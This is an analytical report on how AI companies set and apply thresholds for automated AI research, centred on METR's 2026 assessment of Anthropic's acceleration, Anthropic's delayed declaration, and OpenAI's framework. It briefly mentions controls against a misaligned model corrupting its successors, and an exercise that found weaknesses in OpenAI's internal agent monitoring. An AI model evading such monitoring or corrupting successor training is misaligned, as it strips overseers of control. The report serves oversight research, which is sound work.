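Anthropic's threshold is much lower. Forethought argues for a similar one and places its danger line at AI that could triple the pace of software progress. Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. At triple the pace, it halves three times a year, so better algorithms alone increase effective compute eightfold. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training computation, but starting from AI that may already be close to posing extreme risks. The pace could also be well past triple soon after anyone observes the tripling.

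If automation is gradual, pausing when the pace of software progress has doubled gives some warning before it triples. Going from double to triple takes 3.1 months if automation rises by 5 percentage points a month, and 7.7 months if it rises by 2.

The proposed measurement uses up much of that time because it requires the average pace over 18 months to double, and that average includes the early months when AI was doing little. At 5 points a month, the average doubles less than three weeks before full automation, long after the pace itself has tripled. At 2 points a month, it doubles about eight months before full automation.

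Forethought's six-month version of the condition applies when AI is very likely the cause. A company would meet it 3.7 months before full automation if automation rises by 5 points a month, and 12.9 months before if it rises by 2 points. These figures assume perfect measurement and no delay from training. The 18-month window is too long for a company whose research is quickly becoming automated.

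For a sudden acceleration, Forethought relies instead on its test of research tasks, under which the company pauses when a new model passes. If staff still doubt that the model could speed up research much, a few of them use it in a randomised trial and answer a survey about its effects. If the company then decides to continue, it reviews that decision monthly for six months and prepares another test or trial that would trigger another pause.

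This would work much better in the example of a jump from 60% to 90%. The company would pause after a few employees had tried the model and before it took over most of the remaining research.

The pause could be long. Forethought wants security that holds against both a well-resourced state and the company's own best AI, and controls that prevent a misaligned model from corrupting the development of its successors. A responsible outside organisation would have to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that companies use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment research as on improving capabilities.

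It also proposes a speed limit. The company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and promise to go no faster. This would give the company more time to prepare, whereas most of the other measures help only if they are ready in time. If the limit slowed automation from 5 points a month to 2, the interval after software progress doubled would grow from 6.3 months to 15.8. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises, this one has an exception for a company that would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

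### The cost of acting early

A company could set its trigger even lower, for example at a 50% rise in the pace of software progress. In the timeline, this comes 10.2 months before full automation, 3.9 months earlier than the doubling. But a smaller change is harder to detect, so the slope test takes about eight months instead of six. After another month for the decision, 1.2 months remain. The lower trigger gains the company less than two months and causes more false alarms, because a good idea or a delivery of new chips can easily speed up research by 50% for a while.

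False alarms are expensive if each one stops research. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that protections should prevent more expected damage than they cost, and he counts delays to beneficial uses of AI among the costs. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

This standard allows many false alarms when the possible damage is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt costs $20 billion and the disaster it could prevent would cost $1 trillion. The halt is worth it if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the disaster, so by this calculation a company should accept 49 useless halts for one that works. But the calculation leaves out that a trigger depends on people being willing to obey it, and few employees or investors would put up with a fifth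 useless halt.

Karnofsky's own threshold for AI research is fairly late. To meet it, AI would have to do all the tasks of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or dramatically accelerate progress compared with 2022–24. He thinks it might be important to prepare for a wide range of risks before AI reaches this threshold, including some that seem speculative today.

Karnofsky also suggests a way to settle arguments over whether an alarm is real. Easy tests stop being informative once models pass them, so he says companies should describe in advance the hardest test they could realistically run, which he calls a limit eval. If a model does well on it, they should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability. Such a test could be slow for AI research, because many of the key tasks take months, as Karnofsky notes, and the company in the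 timeline does not have months to spare.

Companies are sometimes willing to act before a danger is confirmed. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity skills, more than three weeks before it was sure. That alarm turned out to be right, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such alarms are wrong.

Much of the disagreement over early triggers goes away if the early response does little harm when it proves unnecessary. If a company starts building a secure data centre when AI does 40% of its research, and the feedback loop never begins, it has spent money on security it may not have needed. Halting research unnecessarily would be a much worse mistake. The reasonable arrangement is to begin preparations that take a long time on weak evidence and to require better evidence for stopping research, while accepting that this evidence will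 never be conclusive.

### Acting on a forecast

A company can also act before the pace doubles if it expects a doubling soon. Anthropic's threshold allows this, and the company relied on it in November.

Suppose a company needs one month to measure how much of its research AI does, one to decide and nine to build its safeguards. It has to start 11 months before full automation. If automation advances by 5 percentage points a month, the company has to start when AI does 45% of the work and software progress is only about 1.4 times its old pace. At 2 points a month, it can wait until 78%. If it expects 2 points a month and sets its trigger at 78%, but automation then advances by 5, it will have 4.4 months instead of 11. So a fixed trigger also depends on a forecast of how fast automation will advance, even if that forecast is unstated.

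If a safeguard takes two years to build, the company would need 26 months, including time for measurement and the decision. If the share of research done by AI rises 5 percentage points a month, it goes from zero to 100% in 20 months. No trigger based on that share could fire early enough, so the company would have to start building the safeguard before AI did any of its research.

Measurements of the current pace are too imprecise to replace forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that METR thought the true speed-up at Anthropic could be between 1.3 and 3 times. If those were multiples of the pace without AI, the timeline would put full automation 9.1 months away at the lower speed-up and 1.4 months away at the higher one, at 5 points a month. A company could still build a good deal in nine months, but in six weeks it could do little except stop.

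Forecasts have a poor record here too. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic then rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and 1.9 within roughly six weeks. A company relying on that forecast would have expected much more time.

Others forecast much faster change from current evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and had seen only the public version. Four days before Anthropic filed its own determination, she also concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Whether a forecast-based trigger fires can therefore depend on whose forecast the company uses.

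Outsiders can debate an observed doubling by looking at the scores, but they have to wait to judge a forecast. If the company stops its research in response to the forecast, they may never find out whether it was right. A company could exploit this by predicting a slowdown when it wants to continue or an acceleration when it wants to impress investors.

When data are secret, outsiders have trouble checking observations and even more trouble judging forecasts based on the same data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

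Companies could make their forecasts easier to check by publishing short-term ones as well. A company might predict the next model's score on its capabilities index, or the share of research that AI will lead in two months. Outsiders could compare these predictions with the results within weeks and get some idea of how much to trust the longer forecasts.

It would also help if a forecast could make a trigger fire earlier but could not delay or prevent it. Anthropic's wording allows both, because even an observed doubling counts only if the company expects further acceleration. A company that had measured a doubling could still decline to declare it by predicting that the pace would level off.

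## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI approached their thresholds

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended share-sale document that it had met its threshold for automated research. For the previous nine months it had told the public, with decreasing confidence, that it was below its thresholds. OpenAI's data also point to faster research, but its policy requires a halt only if research accelerates far more than it has at Anthropic.

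### Anthropic's estimates before August

The first signs came in late 2025, when Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was getting harder to rule out the lower threshold then in force, which was AI that could fully automate entry-level research. It repeated the warning for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though it still judged that the model fell short of the threshold. In its first Risk Report, also from February, it rated the risk from automated research as low.

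METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. METR distrusted the staff survey that Anthropic cited. It also thought the company had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A company that looks mainly for full automation could miss an earlier doubling in the pace of progress.

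Some evidence of a doubling already existed in April, when one calculation in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview put the growth of Anthropic's capabilities index at 1.86 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate in November was close to this, at 1.9. Yet Anthropic described AI's effect on its progress at the time of its analysis as "well short of" a sustained doubling. That was defensible then, because the new trend rested on very few models and one unusually good model could have produced it. By November, METR had more models to work with and a good deal of internal evidence about why they were improving.

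### The two versions of the August report

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August and described the company's models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

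In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Anthropic also let METR read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

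METR's criticism is fair. An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, there was a nearly 50% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic had reasons to put the chance lower, but it still considered a doubling plausible. The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how uncertain it was and how close it was to the threshold.

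METR published a separate review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed it. These judgements are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Anthropic could have announced in August that it might have crossed the threshold and still rated the risk as low.

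### Further estimates in the autumn

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system cards for its next models reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card, from late September, and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. METR's figure of 1.9 followed in November. These numbers may not all measure the same thing, and "at least 1.5" is compatible with a true figure of 2. But someone who read only the public documents could reasonably have thought Anthropic was still well below a doubling, when its private central estimate had been just under 2 since August.

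The last part of the increase comes from unreleased models. METR's estimate included three, which Anthropic calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Nobody outside Anthropic could have scored them without the kind of access METR had.

### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of work for one person. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (units of AI usage), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

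The team held about 15 interviews with key staff. As Mowshowitz quotes METR's description, it also had access to:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- figures for training computation and headcount
- records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become
- surveys of how much AI helped each team
- the amount of code staff produced and the company's spending on AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

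Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the most about the subject met with the team frequently. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information.

METR had not expected a large acceleration. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, METR explains in a German translation of its assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, so something else would have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both. Most of the staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team still disagrees somewhat, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

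The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Boston 25 News quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only chance variation in the scores under one method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis. This wider range covers some of the uncertainty about the method, but neither range accounts for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of real capability.

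When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate its acceleration. For example, with invented figures, if Anthropic now gains 14 points a year and used to gain 7.4, its pace has risen 1.9 times, but if it really used to gain 10, its pace has risen only 1.4 times. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, its scores may reflect real capabilities better than theirs, and 1.9 could be the more meaningful figure.

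METR's estimate could also be too high because benchmarks consist of well-specified problems that a computer or a language model can grade, and AI may be improving much more slowly at messy work. But METR also thinks the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

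### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

These figures allow a simple check against Anthropic's threshold. If the old pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, it adds 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. Progress would then be 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it (1.9/1.18).

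| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2× |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1× |

On this reading, AI would have doubled the pace only if Anthropic were progressing at about 2.7 times its old rate, near the top of METR's range. But the calculation assumes Anthropic would have kept up its old pace without AI. If easy improvements were running out, the pace without AI would have fallen, and AI's contribution would be larger than the table shows. In that case, Anthropic's policy would compare current progress with the fastest pace the company had sustained. If that was the pace METR used as its baseline, 1.9 is just below a doubling.

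The evidence therefore does not settle whether the threshold had been reached by October. The central figures are slightly or somewhat below 2, and the uncertainty extends well above and below it. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but someone who insisted on proof would have concluded that it had not.

Staff estimates suggest a larger effect. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Staff had reported half that gain with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the growth model with λ = 0.6, and with hardware and algorithms contributing equally to normal progress, a 12-fold gain for all research staff would make overall progress about 2.7 times as fast. A sixfold gain would make it roughly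 twice as fast.

The sixfold figure may match the index better, since finished models mostly reflect research from earlier months. If the 12-fold figure were accurate too, progress should speed up noticeably in the next few models. But these polls are informal, people who choose to use the newest model may be those it helps most, and developers have previously misjudged even whether AI was speeding up or slowing down their work. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling from AI, but hard to interpret.

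AI was still mostly assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. So the pace had roughly doubled while people still directed the work, which METR had warned in May could happen.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, training computation or computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This is relevant to the dispute over whether a software-only loop needs more hardware, because if experiments were already limiting progress, internal data should show it. But Anthropic's hardware is still growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if that growth stopped. METR's understanding of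 the bottlenecks also changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it may have missed some.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not publish included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the removals, say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and describe in general terms what it had seen.

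The public can therefore examine the index result, but has to trust METR on causes and bottlenecks, which matter most for predicting whether progress will keep speeding up. METR admits that people have to rely on its judgement more than they should for a question this important. Mowshowitz suspects that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so it may not be decisive.

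Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The examination would have given outsiders useful evidence, because a company that is accelerating could reduce the danger by moving more of its computing power to safety work.

METR's independence also has limits. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Both disclosures make the assessment more credible, but METR's check still depends on the company's goodwill, which makes it weaker than one the company could not refuse.

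Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied for the company, is also its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He therefore has a central role in applying the policy METR was examining. In his statement, which ETV Bharat published in full, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

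This argument is serious, but it applies mainly to methods, since a description of what speeds up research could help other companies speed up theirs. An overall estimate of how much AI has accelerated research reveals much less about how to achieve it, yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited METR's more detailed estimates of acceleration. A government body with access to the full text could check the evidence without giving it to competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the text.

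### The prospectus and the declaration

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. American law makes companies liable to investors for material misstatements in a prospectus, so statements about AI research carry more legal weight there than in a voluntary safety policy.

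Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If his reading is right, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it needs automated research to compete, while its safety policy treats that research as a danger that calls for stronger protections.

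The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic's 2 November amendment to its prospectus filled in most of the missing financial figures, including $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fell due within the year to September 2027. Spending on this scale could speed up progress by itself, and it will make future accelerations harder to attribute to AI. Under Anthropic's policy, an acceleration counts only if it plausibly comes in large part from automated research.

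In an earlier version of the document, Anthropic expected that it might meet the threshold "soon". In the amended version that Zinner quotes, it considered the threshold met because of its overall progress and the models it expected to build, not because current models had already doubled the pace. Observer's account of the 10 November amendment covers the company's share price and spending but does not mention the threshold, so an investor could easily have followed that day's news without learning of the declaration.

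The reasoning fits the evidence. An observed doubling was hard to establish, but the policy also counts an expected one. If the pace was already around 1.9 times the old rate, AI was taking over more of the research, and nobody had found a bottleneck, the company had to expect only a small further increase to expect a doubling. To justify not declaring that the threshold had been met, it would have had to argue that the acceleration was about to stop.

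### How late the declaration came

The condition may have been true by 15 July, if METR's review is right. By 14 August at the latest, when Anthropic finished the private version of its Risk Report, it had evidence that the condition might be true. It declared the threshold met on 10 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic's models have plausibly crossed the threshold, in METR's later judgement | 0 |
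| 14 August | Anthropic tells the public that the speed-up is below 2, and writes privately that it may be above 2 | 30 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of a doubling | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met | 118 |

If the condition was true in July, Anthropic needed no more than a month to find evidence of it and about three more to act. In 118 days at 1.9 times the old pace, a company makes progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. The delay between private doubt and public declaration was much longer than the delay in getting the first evidence, although the usual worry is that a lagging indicator takes too long to reveal an acceleration.

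Part of that delay was useful. In August, Anthropic's central estimate was still below the threshold and METR's assessment had only just begun, so it was reasonable to wait for better evidence before declaring, especially since the company had invited outsiders to provide it. But Anthropic could have published the range of plausible values in August without more evidence, which would have given other companies and governments the same warning three months earlier.

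The delay could have had more serious consequences in a faster loop. In the illustrative timeline, if AI takes over another 5 percentage points of the work each month, overall progress doubles 3.2 months before full automation. A company that took 3.9 months to declare would do so after AI had taken over all of the research. At Anthropic, people were still directing the research in November, so either the doubling came later than July, automation was advancing more slowly than in the timeline, or the remaining tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

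How much time remained is uncertain. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's ratings of its own research and expects Claude to lead most of it by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The declaration would then have come a little under 14 months before near-full automation. That is enough time to finish Anthropic's planned monitoring, which is due in January, but probably not enough to reach SL4 from the security level that most leading developers are thought to have. The real interval could be considerably longer, because Todd's forecast depends on the share of tasks that Claude leads, which can rise without saving much time. It could also be shorter if progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

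The declaration required few immediate changes because most of Anthropic's measures for automated research were already under way. The main new duty was to show outside reviewers nearly complete versions of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and METR had already read the private August report. The policy requires a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead or when strong evidence shows that its competitors are safe. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model, on 9 November, the day before it filed the amendment.

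This makes Anthropic's experience a test of whether a company will notice a first doubling and admit it. Anthropic did both, after the speed-up had begun but before AI could improve itself without people. But it did so when a declaration would do the company little harm, and after an outside organisation had published much the same finding. A company whose policy required it to stop all research would have had a much stronger reason to dispute an estimate of 1.97. We also cannot tell from this case whether three months would be quick enough in a self-sustaining loop, where the pace would keep rising while the company decided.

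### OpenAI's self-improvement category

OpenAI would not have to halt over an acceleration like Anthropic's. The lagging indicator for its Critical level requires a new generation of models in about four weeks instead of 20. At 1.9 times the old pace, a generation would take between 10 and 11 weeks. At 3 times the old pace, the highest figure METR would not find surprising, it would take nearly seven weeks.

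The other route to Critical is a superhuman research agent. In September, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet. It still describes an automated researcher as a future goal, and The Indian Express reports that it was "making strong progress" towards building one by March 2028. Astra's Critical rating applied only to cybersecurity.

The High level, which is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, is much closer. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday in its research organisation. If an agent accomplished as much in an hour as such an engineer does in about a third of an hour, the agents would match one assistant per person. That seems a modest assumption, since agents can write code much faster than people. But people often had to step in on the longer tasks, and the running time includes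 failed attempts.

OpenAI's published figures therefore make it plausible, but do not establish, that the company has reached its High level. Deciding this requires an estimate of how much useful research the agents add, and the framework leaves the decision to OpenAI. The level's only specific safeguard is stronger security, so a late decision would delay that security but would not let research continue when it should have stopped.

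Outsiders have less evidence about OpenAI's acceleration than about Anthropic's. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers together is weak evidence about any one of them, because a company could be well above or below the combined trend. According to the LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line, no external organisation evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement.

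METR has also worked inside OpenAI, but on a different question. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production systems, though METR has not verified this. The exercise shows that OpenAI can give outsiders access to sensitive internal systems. An assessment of its research pace would need similar access to the scores of unreleased models and to records of how much of the research its agents do.
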